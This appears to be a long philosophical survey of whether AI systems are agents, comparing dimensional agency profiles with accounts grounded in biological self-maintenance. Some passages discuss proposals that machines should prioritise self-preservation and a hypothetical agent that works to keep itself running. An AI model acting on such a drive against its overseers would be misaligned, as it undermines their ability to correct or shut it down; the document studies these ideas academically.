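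- Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. Recognizing one's own body in a mirror is one of its middle levels.

Perceptual richness has its own parts, which for vision are how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it notices, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. Birch and colleagues say that if one species does better on all three, it has richer visual experience overall. If each species does better on at least one part, it may be best to compare the parts separately. The philosopher Leonard Dung applies the same rule to agency as a whole.

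### Three sets of dimensions

Dung describes agency on five dimensions. He distinguishes levels on most of them, though he gives no lower level for intentionality.

| Dimension | Lowest level above zero | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It seeks or maintains some state across many situations | It chooses actions by working out what each would lead to and how good that would be |
| Autonomy | It can become active without a prompt | It also relies more on learning than on what its designer built in |
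| Efficacy | It changes a virtual or physical environment itself, while a person supervises and assists | It acts on the physical world without help or supervision |
| Planning | It has learned to value some outcomes for what they make possible | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | None given | It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

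At the lowest level of goal-directedness, which comes from Dennett, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A pocket calculator has no goal in this sense, since there is no state that it keeps seeking. Autonomy here means operational autonomy, the ability to start and carry on activity without someone else's intervention. Efficacy can be low even when the other four dimensions are high, as in people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes.

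In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook collected properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers have associated with agency, then merged those that overlapped. This left eight dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons), structural coherence (having parts that work together), embodiment, flexibility, learning, and temporal coherence (coordinating earlier actions with later ones).

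Crook's main example is a video recommendation network trained to maximize the time people spend watching. Crook rates it high on goal-directedness and structural coherence, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It rates low to moderate on autonomy and temporal coherence, because it acts only when a user turns up and remembers little. It has almost no reflexivity or embodiment. The shape of this profile differs from those of a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot, though the levels are Crook's rough estimates.

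Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, assign AI agents levels from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale, adapted from one that engineers use for self-driving cars, measures how little oversight a system needs. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one goal directly to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from a single task to everything people can do with their minds.

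Their efficacy scale gives a system 1, 2 or 3 points for how much it can change its environment. It adds 1 point if the system affects the world through people, 2 if it acts on physical objects itself, and none if the environment is simulated. A system that can only observe scores 0. Complete control of a simulated world therefore scores 3, the same as a small direct effect on the physical world.

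They applied the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These accounts treat learning differently. Crook makes it a separate dimension, and Dung requires it for high autonomy and for any planning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no dimension for it, so their profiles can't show that a deployed model has stopped learning from reward. Language models looked out of order on Dennett's tower because they lack this learning once deployed.

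### A bacterium, a chess engine, a chat model and an agent

Dung judged that language models on their own lack both autonomy and efficacy. ChatGPT starts only when someone prompts it, and someone has to act on its text. This is still true of a plain chat model, but many current systems are AI agents.

Such an agent can work for hours on one instruction. The surrounding program can also start it on a schedule or when a message arrives. Dung counts the characters controlled by a video game's AI as minimally autonomous because, once a person starts the game, they carry on without further prompting. By that standard, the agent is minimally autonomous too, even though a person set it up to run this way. It doesn't choose its main goal, though. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) says that people still mostly set AI agents' goals, leaving the agents free only to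 form subgoals and carry out plans.

The agent's efficacy depends on its permissions. If a person has to approve and carry out every step, it has no efficacy in Dung's sense. If it runs commands itself while a person watches and corrects it, its efficacy is low. If it runs unsupervised, its level is unclear, because Dung reserves the high level for acting on the physical world. For example, an agent that transfers money between bank accounts is not acting in a game, but it isn't moving objects either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's categories don't cover this case either, since a bank transfer is neither simulated nor physical and needn't go through a person.

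The table below applies Dung's definitions to this agent and three other systems. The chess engine learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and plays on a virtual board. The chat model answers immediately and has no tools or notes.

| Dimension | Bacterium | Chess engine | Chat model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High | Minimal | High |
| Autonomy | Minimal | None | None | Minimal |
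| Efficacy | High | Low | None | Low or high |
| Planning | None | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate |
| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear | Unclear |

The bacterium's surprisingly high efficacy follows from the definition, because a bacterium acts on the physical world without anyone's help. The engine rates high on goal-directedness because it works out where its moves lead and compares the results. Its planning counts only because it learned which positions are useful. An engine whose programmers had supplied all its chess knowledge would get nothing for planning, even if it looked as many moves ahead.

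Current agents also seem to belong at a high level of goal-directedness. Psychologists test for this level in animals by training them to work for a food, making the food unattractive, and seeing whether the animals stop working for it. Telling the agent at the levers to avoid food is a similar test, and current agents would very likely pass it.

Intentionality is the hardest dimension to judge. Language models can write out reasons for a choice and revise them when someone objects, but the reasons sometimes leave out what determined the choice.

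### Higher, lower or neither

For Dung, one system has more agency than another overall if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

By this rule, the agent has more agency than the chess engine. It also has more than the chat model if both run on the same kind of model, because the agent then has whatever intentionality the chat model has. The bacterium can't be ranked against the engine, because only the bacterium starts its own activity and only the engine compares outcomes. The bacterium can't be ranked against the chat model either.

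The ranking of the other two pairs depends on the unclear levels. The engine ranks above the chat model unless the chat model has some intentionality. The agent ranks above the bacterium only if acting on computers without supervision counts as high efficacy.

Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that some pairs are ranked and others aren't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't use Dung's rule, but applying it to their table ranks three of the six pairs. It puts Claude above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. Neither Claude nor the car ranks above the other, because the car needs less oversight but Claude can do more kinds of task.

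Adding up the levels would rank every pair of systems, but the order would depend on how much each dimension counts. The car has a total of 14 and Claude has 13, but if generality counted three times, the car would have 18 and Claude 19. ChatGPT-3.5 isn't higher than Claude on any dimension, so no weighting could put it above Claude. This is a good reason for Dung's rule, which ranks two systems only when they would come in the same order under every weighting that gives each dimension some weight.

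The rule ranks fewer pairs as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the dimensions were unrelated and no two systems ever tied. Then

chance that one of two systems ranks above the other = 2 × (1/2)^d = 1/2^(d − 1)

where d is the number of dimensions. The chance is 1 in 8 with four dimensions, 1 in 16 with Dung's five, and 1 in 128 with Crook's eight. Real dimensions probably tend to rise together, which would raise these chances. If they rose together perfectly, every pair would have a ranking, as on a ladder.

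### What is left of the ladder

Dung keeps minimal goal-directedness as a bottom rung. Without it, he says, a system scores zero on the other four dimensions and isn't an agent. Planning and acting on reasons obviously need goals, but it is less obvious that autonomy and efficacy do. Dung admits that a robot choosing its movements at random could, strictly speaking, start its own activity and affect the world. He excludes it because its behavior would have no systematic purpose.

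The bottom rung is therefore partly a decision about what to call an agent, and other accounts draw the line elsewhere. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) says an agent must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals in several steps, and keep track of its surroundings between interactions. Simple chatbots fail these conditions, although Dung counts them as minimal agents. By contrast, *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* treats the self as a pattern of related factors, none of which is necessary.

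Each dimension is still a ladder, because its levels are ordered. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, for example, a system at the top level of goal complexity can also do everything at the levels below. These short ladders are easier to defend than a single long one, because the levels on each differ in degree of roughly the same thing.

Profiles can still fail to fit a system when one dimension combines two conditions. For high autonomy, Dung requires a system to start its own activity and to rely mainly on learning. Suppose a system always waits for a prompt but learns from every answer it gives. It would meet the second condition without the first, which is the same problem a language model poses for Dennett's tower. Splitting autonomy into one dimension for starting activity and one for learning would solve the problem, but only by adding another dimension.

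### Choosing the dimensions

If every awkward case can justify adding another dimension, it is hard to see where to stop. Birch and colleagues admit that no number of dimensions would capture every interesting difference, so the choice has to be practical. They offered their five as broad categories that others could divide further. According to *All animals are conscious in their own way*, Dung and Newen have since used ten dimensions, which cover how animals process information as well as what they experience.

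Dung defends his dimensions on the grounds that they are useful and that earlier theories had already linked each of them to agency. He wants an account of agency to stay fairly close to how people use the word, so that it doesn't become an account of something else. These limits are reasonable, but they allow several different lists. Generality is one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions but isn't on Dung's list, and without it the Waymo car would rank above Claude.

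The same word can also refer to different things. Dung gives a plain chat model no autonomy because it can't start by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 level 2 autonomy because it produces answers without step-by-step guidance. Both judgments are sensible, but someone who compared the profiles without reading the definitions would think the researchers disagreed about the model.

Bent addresses the worry that five dimensions are too simple and points out that people can add more as AI develops. But a new dimension can also remove rankings that people were relying on. If A ranks above B on five dimensions, a sixth can leave the pair unranked, though it can't put B above A.

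Crook, by contrast, argues that the particular list doesn't matter much. His main point is that AI systems can be hard to deal with while lacking the features by which people recognize agents, and he expects other reasonable lists to show the same thing. This makes the choice of list less important for that conclusion, but it doesn't show which list to use for others.

### Overlapping dimensions

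Two dimensions can be correlated and still be distinct, as height and weight are. Birch and colleagues say such a correlation would be an interesting result rather than a problem. They require only that no two dimensions be the same thing under different names. Temporality and selfhood meet this requirement, for example, because an animal could have a continuous flow of experience without being aware of itself as the one having it.

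Dung makes a similar claim about his four dimensions other than goal-directedness. A system could in principle be high on any selection of them and low on the rest. He also tries not to count the same ability twice. Butlin argues that machines act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to choose valuable outcomes. Dung already counts this as high goal-directedness, so he requires more for intentionality.

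Learning still affects two of his dimensions, because a system that has learned nothing can't have high autonomy or any planning. Crook's list has more overlap. He groups related terms under each dimension, and several terms appear under two. "Unity-of-purpose", for example, belongs to both goal-directedness and structural coherence, so a system that lacks it could score lower on both.

Some dimensions depend on others by definition. Chai and Railton describe agents by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Expectation combines representation with goals to give each available action an expected value, so no system could have it without the other two. Autonomy is the ability to use the other six without outside control. These dependencies form a small ladder within the profile, which is better supported than Dennett's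 because its order follows from how the capacities are defined.

Dimensions can also overlap because one capacity depends on another. Bent separates temporal coherence, the ability to keep track of things over time, from learning and from pursuing goals, but says that it makes complex goals possible and that learning often depends on it. If so, a low level on one dimension limits the others. This is the dependence claim applied to particular pairs of capacities, which researchers can test one at a time. Agents that kept their earlier reasoning scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence for such a link.

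### Levels without measurements

None of these profiles rests on an established set of tests. Birch and colleagues said they could not yet measure all five of their dimensions numerically. Bent rated systems by description and asked for numerical measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also left consistent measurement to later work, but they suggested two starting points. Goal complexity could be measured by the length of the tasks a system completes, as in METR's time horizons. Efficacy could be measured by empowerment, which is how much a system's actions can influence what it later senses.

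Dung replies that his dimensions are definite enough to investigate. Observers can usually see whether a system needs someone to start it or act for it. They can check for high goal-directedness by inspecting how the system works or by changing the value of an outcome.

Inspecting a system and testing its behavior can give different answers. Suppose a programmer reverses the chess engine's score for the end of the game, so that losing becomes good, but leaves its learned estimates of other positions alone. Near the end of a game, the engine's search reaches final positions, so it starts trying to lose. Earlier in the game, the search relies on the old estimates, so the engine mostly keeps playing to win. Inspection shows that the engine compares outcomes throughout, but the behavioral test gives different results at different points in the game, and averaging those results would hide the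 difference.

Profiles of AI systems also go out of date quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that tools, memory or a new setting can change a profile while the underlying model stays the same, and they recommend reassessing systems for each use. A biologist can expect a description of a species to hold for a long time, but a user can change an AI agent's level of efficacy by ticking a box that lets it run commands without approval.

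Rough levels may still be enough for a partial order, because ranking two systems by Dung's rule requires knowing only which is higher on each dimension, not by how much. Comparing the same model with and without tools is therefore fairly safe, but comparing a bacterium with a language model requires judgments that nobody knows how to make precise.

### Description or explanation

A profile could describe a system accurately without explaining its behavior. For example, saying that a chat model never writes first because it has no autonomy explains nothing, since having no autonomy means never starting anything by itself.

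Dung argues that profiles are more informative than the alternatives. Profiles show how a bacterium and an AI agent differ, while calling both "agents" does not. They also preserve what was right in the simpler statements, since one can still say that a system isn't an agent or, when his rule allows it, that one system has more agency than another. He adds that drawing more distinctions gives an account more to use in explanations.

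The argument works well against a plain division into agents and everything else. It is weaker against a ladder, which draws fewer distinctions than a profile but makes riskier predictions, for example that a system that plans also learns from reward. Dung's profile can't be wrong about which capacities go together, because it treats its dimensions as separable and so makes almost no claim about that.

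Crook tries to use profiles to explain why people may be careful with some agents but not others. People tend to recognize an agent because it has a body, moves on its own, and pursues goals consistently over time. Some features that make an agent hard to deal with, such as fast learning and flexible adaptation, are less visible. A stray dog has both kinds of feature, so a runner notices it and takes care. People may not think to be careful with a video recommender, which has mostly the less visible kind.

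Crook sets four conditions for blaming such a profile for a harm:

1. The person comes to harm by acting against goals they have chosen on reflection, such as getting enough sleep.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximizing something that depends on their doing so.
3. The harm would have been smaller if the system had been less capable as an agent.
4. The harm would also have been smaller if the person had recognized it as an agent.

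Crook thinks compulsive viewing plausibly meets all four conditions. Many people say they watch for longer than they want to, and one study linked recommender systems to excessive use of video sites. The fourth condition has the least support. Studies have found that people respond differently to a system depending on whether it is described as an algorithm or as AI, but Crook calls this evidence only suggestive.

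If the fourth condition holds, the whole profile helps to explain the harm, because the low levels matter as well as the high ones. A ladder could not easily show this, since a system's position on it depends only on how much the system can do. If Crook's explanation is right, telling viewers clearly that they are dealing with something that pursues a goal should make them more careful. If it made no difference, that would be evidence against the explanation.

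Chai and Railton look for an explanation in how the capacities work together. An agent expects a result, acts, compares what happens with what it expected, and revises its expectations. This cycle explains why a robot vacuum cleaner gets better at covering a room while a speck of dust blown along the same path does not. It also explains why some combinations of capacities should be more useful than others. For example, an agent that can form expectations but can't revise them will keep making the same mistake.

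This recovers some of the ladder's predictive power without its single order. A person choosing an agent for a long job could use such links to decide what to test. If the agent plans well but its profile shows little learning, the obvious test is to see what it does when a plan stops working. A profile on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions would give no reason to run that test, because it doesn't record learning.

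## Does agency have to start with self-maintenance?

Dung puts minimal goal-directedness, which a chess engine has, on the bottom rung of agency. Other philosophers and biologists think agency starts lower down, with the work a living thing does to keep itself alive. If they are right, a language model is missing the bottom rung rather than one in the middle, so it has no agency, however well it plans or proves theorems.

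These thinkers care about biological autonomy, which a system has when it produces and maintains itself and thereby sets its own norms. The autonomy on Dung's list is operational. An unconscious hospital patient has hardly any operational autonomy but still has biological autonomy, because the patient's body keeps repairing itself. A self-driving car has operational autonomy but lacks biological autonomy.

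### From staying alive to acting

In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an artifact counts as one thing because people treat it as one, whereas an organism's identity is its own. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later described how this works in a cell and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. The cell's reactions make its molecules and its membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue.

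Ezequiel Di Paolo stressed that this arrangement is precarious. He and Evan Thompson used the term "sense-making" for how an organism's surroundings come to matter to it. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio distinguished a constitutive side of agency, in which the organism keeps producing itself, from an interactive side, in which it acts in its environment in ways that help it continue.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, drew on this tradition for an argument that has roughly four steps:

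1. A living thing must keep working in order to exist. A stone lasts if nothing happens to it, but a cell that stops making and repairing its parts falls apart.
2. A living thing can therefore cease to exist, so it has something at stake.
3. What is at stake sets norms, meaning standards by which events are good or bad for the organism. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the metabolism going, and a chemical that damages the membrane is bad. This would be true even if nobody had ever observed a bacterium.
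4. Norms make movement into action. A bacterium swimming toward sugar can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organization. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

The move from the second step to the third is the hardest to defend. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax, and the burning vapor produces more heat. A flame can also go out. Yet few people would say that it ought to get more air, or that a draft is literally bad for it.

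A defender of the self-maintenance view can answer that a flame does nothing about its situation. It doesn't move toward fresh wax when its fuel runs low, as a bacterium moves toward sugar. That explains why the flame isn't an agent, but it also suggests that being able to cease to exist isn't enough to create norms. Norms may depend more on regulation than on the risk of ceasing to exist, and machines can regulate things without being at risk.

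### Three conditions

Barandiaran and his coauthors compared definitions of agency from several fields and found that nearly all describe a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this into three conditions and argued that a system must meet all three to be an agent.

The first is individuality, which requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on forever. This is a good argument that some systems must mark themselves off, but it doesn't quite show that every agent must.

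Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what it does. This can't be defined by who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still acting. It also can't be defined by which side has more influence, because gravity controls nearly the whole descent both for someone who dives off a cliff and for someone who falls off it, and the two cases differ only in a split second at the start.

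Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker idea, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. Each affects the other, under a set of conditions Q:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

These two equations treat both sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a third, in which the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, for a limited time:

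Δp = H(S)

For the diver, p includes standing on solid ground. A few muscle movements change that condition, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Likewise, the bird's small wing movements determine how the wind moves it.

The last condition is normativity, which requires the system to regulate its interactions by norms of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they don't serve any norm, so they aren't actions. *Defining Agency* applies the conditions to five cases:

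| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell in passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Judgments about agency apply to particular interactions, so a kitten isn't the agent when its mother warms it but can be one when it chases a string.

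These conditions lead to a more exact definition of an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Any of these processes would run down if separated from the network. The network's own organization determines how it depends on its environment. The network also adjusts its interactions with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

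This definition doesn't mention cells or chemistry, and Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that its three conditions don't require a system to be alive. The processes could be patterns of brain activity, social practices or habits. Life is still sufficient for agency on this account, at least when the organism has to regulate its interactions.

Habits help answer the objection that people do many things that don't keep them alive. A hunger striker is plainly acting, even though she is risking her life. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that maintains its own identity through what the person does. In their example, a philosopher is struggling to write a paper, and this immediate goal makes sense within a network of interests and plans. On this reading, the hunger striker damages her body while maintaining herself as someone with certain commitments.

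This extension makes the account much more plausible for humans, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If a network of habits can ground norms, machines can't be excluded for lacking a metabolism, only for lacking habits that sustain themselves through use. A deployed model has stable patterns of behavior, but use doesn't strengthen them in the weights and disuse doesn't weaken them.

### A library that talks

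Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail that of interactional asymmetry.

They reach the first verdict because people and other machines keep the model in existence. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text as the model processes it, the fixed set of operations that transform that text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it runs. None of these produces or maintains the others the way a cell's reactions maintain its membrane.

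On normativity, they point out that nothing the model does puts it at risk of breaking down, and that developers choose the error measure that defines its success. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output, but only when asked. This evidence is weaker now, because models that reason in writing often find their own mistakes without a prompt from the user. The source of the standard supports the verdict better, since a model that corrects an error in a proof is still meeting a standard that people gave it.

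The third verdict is only partial because a model's output becomes part of its next input. A chat model needs a prompt to start, but after that it partly directs its own behavior, especially in a harness with tools and memory. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

They call language models' output "purpose-structured" because the models learned from text that people wrote for a purpose. They also call it "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps it within bounds that people find sensible. But they call what the model does an operation rather than an action, because someone else can define an operation from outside, by the end state it should reach, whereas an agent defines its own actions.

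They call the result a "library-that-talks". Reading a library's books takes time and skill, but this library answers questions in conversation. Users supply part of the conversation, much as people do when they imagine what an absent friend would say. A language model produces actual replies, though no one means anything by them.

The name fits a chat model better than an AI agent, which can work for hours and change files, unlike an ordinary library. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this. A system that responds to commands in ordinary language can also write commands for itself, and they think this ability brings it closest to human agency. They still class it as an automaton, a machine that carries out long sequences of operations without supervision but doesn't define its own identity or norms.

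### Mimicry and language

Jaeger (2023) takes a stricter view in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He thinks even the term "AI agent" is a mistake, and that "algorithm" would do. In his view, an organism's first goal is to keep making itself, which nobody gave it as a goal. An algorithm may choose among tasks without supervision, but people supplied its instructions, its data and the environment it runs in, so it always works on someone else's behalf.

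Jaeger's argument is better if it rests on what happens when a goal isn't met, and not only on where the goal came from. A bacterium didn't choose to need sugar, and evolution shaped how it finds it. An employee can also spend all day on an employer's goals and still be an agent. But a bacterium that finds no food dies, whereas a language model's wrong answer harms the user or the company.

Jaeger adds two other differences. Unlike computers, organisms don't separate software from hardware. They also live in a "large world" where problems are vague and information is scarce, whereas an algorithm has only a small world where everything is already well defined. He concludes that no improvement in computing power or data would let algorithms surpass people in general intelligence, and predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory.

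This argument mixes a claim about what AI systems are with a claim about what they will be able to do. The second claim has become harder to defend over the past few years, as the leading models have learned the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them and language models have produced new proofs. Jaeger could answer that games and mathematics are still small worlds. But even if he were completely wrong about capability, these systems still wouldn't manufacture themselves.

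Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply similar ideas to language, the capacity that seems to place models at the top of Dennett's tower. They reject two assumptions they find behind claims about language models: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that the data contain everything essential about it. They see language as something people do together, which they call "languaging". Text leaves out parts of it, including gestures, tone, hesitations and what people choose not to say.

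Birhane and McGann argue that a person speaks to manage a tension in a shared activity. At a job interview, a candidate's answer deals with the question but may create a new difficulty, such as having to justify a claim, and this keeps the conversation going. They conclude that language requires embodiment, participation and precariousness, which means having something to lose, as the candidate could lose the job by saying the wrong thing. They find all three missing in language models.

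Birhane and McGann also think basic language is more like an adult's exchanges with a baby who can't yet talk than like an exchange of text to which engineers could later add a body. The exchanges with the baby have no grammar, but they involve two bodies and something that matters to both people.

According to this claim, the top floor depends on the floors below it. If it is correct, a model that writes fluently but lacks the lower floors hasn't reached the Gregorian floor, because what it produces isn't language in the full sense. However, no improvement in the writing could count against the claim. Birhane and McGann compare the models to an Airbus, which flies very well but from which we learn little about hummingbirds. The comparison is fair if the question is how humans use language. It is less helpful for finding out what a system can do with words, because an Airbus can fly even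 though it doesn't fly as a hummingbird does.

### A need written into the reward

If self-maintenance is the missing rung, engineers could try to build it in. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer simply decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived reward from bodily needs instead. Their model has a set point for each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar. For a single quantity, in its simplest form:

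drive = distance between the current level and the set point

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

Suppose an animal's energy is at 6 and its set point is 10. A meal raises the energy to 9, so the distance from the set point falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If the animal eats the same meal again, its energy rises to 12, the distance grows from 1 to 2, and the reward is −1. The same food is first a reward and then a punishment, which couldn't happen if the designer had fixed the value of food at 1.

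The full model combines several needs and usually gives large deviations disproportionate weight. For a single need, squaring the distance from the ideal level does this. If the ideal level is 10, going from 6 to 7 brings a reward of 16 − 9 = 7, while going from 9 to 10 brings only 1 − 0 = 1, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes its total reward also minimizes its total deviation from the set point, provided that it discounts later rewards. To see why discounting matters, suppose one animal's energy rises straight from 6 to 9, for a reward of 3. Another animal's energy first falls from 6 to 2, for a reward of −4, and then rises to 9 as it eats, for a reward of 7. Without discounting, both have a total of 3, although the second nearly starved. If rewards one step later count for only nine-tenths as much, the second animal's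 total is −4 + 0.9 × 7 = 2.3, so the direct route is better.

The model can also explain behavior that prevents a need from arising. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature shrank until it disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to compensate in advance. A simulated agent that could either warm itself at the cue or do nothing also learned to warm itself.

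This partly explains the inborn reinforcers of Dennett's Skinnerian creatures. In a real animal, food is reinforcing because it brings the body closer to a state in which it can survive.

In a simulation, "energy" is a number that a programmer connected to another number called "reward". The program runs just as well when energy is 0 as when it is 10. The programmer could add a rule that deletes the agent when its energy runs out. The agent would then have something to lose, but its parts still wouldn't maintain one another. Its memory wouldn't decay when energy was low, and eating wouldn't rebuild anything.

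The set point raises another difficulty. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a component that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the system, is an outside constraint on that system. A set point that stays at 10 whatever else changes in the agent is such a constraint. The simulated need fails their test because its norm is fixed, not because it is simulated. A program might pass if its processes sustained one another and its norms depended on how they did so.

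Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed giving a machine a body it could lose. They objected that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out whose goals they are. They thought an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals, as living things do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expected soft robotics to provide the materials and deep learning to help. The robot would have to monitor its own internal state to notice threats.

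A torn robot is damaged whether or not anyone has written a rule about it, so its vulnerability is more than a number in a program. But even a robot that avoids damage can be switched off for a month and stay in much the same condition, whereas a cell that stops its metabolism usually falls apart. To maintain itself as a cell does, the robot would have to use its activity to renew the parts that make that activity possible.

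### Has the subject changed?

Dung thinks an account of agency should allow agents to arise through evolution, design or some other process, and to be made of different materials, including silicon. Otherwise, he says, we would have to deny that an AI system was an agent even if it behaved and functioned exactly like a human. He accepts that research might show that only living things can be agents, but he doesn't want the definition to assume this.

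His requirement counts against Jaeger more than against Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition is already neutral in both respects. Their definition is arguably more neutral about origins than Butlin's account, which requires a history of learning. Under their definition, a replica of a person that arose by chance in a swamp could be an agent at once, because it would maintain itself from the first moment.

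The example of the perfect imitation is also less decisive than it looks. If "functions exactly like a human" includes maintaining itself, the AI system would meet the three conditions, and nobody would have to deny its agency. If the phrase covers only thought and behavior, then anyone who uses the example is assuming that self-maintenance isn't part of how an agent functions, which is the point in dispute.

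A more serious complaint is that the self-maintenance view explains life rather than purposive behavior. Rosenblueth and his coauthors called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful, and its course is no less directed because it destroys itself when it hits its target. Someone trying to avoid the torpedo needs to know how it steers, but doesn't need to know that it can't repair itself.

Two papers base their accounts of agency on very different examples. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use a bacterium as their model of basic agency and find that current AI lacks it, though they leave open that future systems might have it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, start from humans and higher animals and avoid making life a requirement. They hold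 that an agent's actions must depend on what it has learned and done as an individual, as when a cat develops a liking for pushing glasses off tables. They think a single-celled organism regulates itself but isn't an agent, because its response to something like light depends on its kind and not on its own experience.

So a bacterium is the clearest example of an agent on Jaeger's account and not an agent on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's, which means the two accounts can't be describing the same property. Yet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also concluded that the language models of 2024 weren't agents, and suggested that adding memory and tools could be a way to build one. Notes that carry over between sessions would matter a lot on their account but little on Jaeger's.

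Defenders of self-maintenance can reply that the torpedo's goal is a goal only for the people who fired it. They want to explain how a standard of success can belong to the system itself, which an account of steering leaves out. That question seems legitimate, but it is a separate one, and answering it doesn't show that a system without biological autonomy must be bad at pursuing goals.

### An agent that pays its own bills

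An AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would be a hard case for both sides. Suppose it starts with $200 and rents computing for $20 a day. It pays the bill by doing programming jobs it finds online. Nobody else will pay for it, and the provider stops the program when its account is empty.

This agent has a loop that an ordinary chat model lacks. It earns money by working, and the money pays for the computing that keeps it running. If any step fails, the others soon stop. The provider's power supply isn't part of the loop, because it would continue without the agent, just as the sun would shine without plants. The loop also helps settle what counts as one individual. Two copies of the same model with separate accounts would be two individuals, since one could go broke while the other prospered.

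But going broke isn't quite like dying, because the weights and notes would remain on a disk and someone could restart the agent a year later. Some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years, so a long pause doesn't by itself rule out biological autonomy. However, a bacterium made the parts that survive in its spore, while the agent made only its notes. The agent maintains its activity, but people made and maintain nearly everything else.

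The agent needs computing because of how it is built. One might object that it has to earn only because of the provider's prices, but those are part of its environment. If computing became free, the agent would no longer have to work but would still need computing, just as a zoo animal doesn't have to hunt but still needs food.

The remaining question is whether the agent acts on this need. When its balance fell, it might take quicker jobs or switch to a cheaper model, which would help keep it running. These changes would be weak evidence that it acts on the need if its instructions included the line "never let the balance fall below $50". The obvious test is to delete that line. If the agent then did unpaid work until the provider stopped it, it would have a need but wouldn't regulate its behavior to meet that need. If it kept protecting its balance, it would come much closer to meeting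 all three conditions.

It might do so only because it had learned from human writing that workers should avoid going broke. Even so, it would have a reasonable claim to agency under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. They accept that social norms come partly from outside, as long as the individual internalizes them and is affected in some way by success or failure. Jaeger would presumably reject the agent's claim, because it still doesn't make its own components.

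The company that runs a model may already be a better candidate. The model earns revenue, the revenue pays for engineers and electricity, and the engineers keep the model working. Tomczyk argues that the self-maintenance approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show autonomous agency in groups and human-machine systems. If so, the model might be something like an organ of an agent, and AI would have some connection to agency, though the company gets much of its agency from the people in it.

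The self-funding agent raises another problem for Dung's side. Suppose a second agent has the same model, jobs and display of a falling balance, but a company secretly pays its bills whatever happens. The two agents would have the same level, or very nearly, on all five of Dung's dimensions and would make the same choices as their balances fell, even though only the first has anything at stake.

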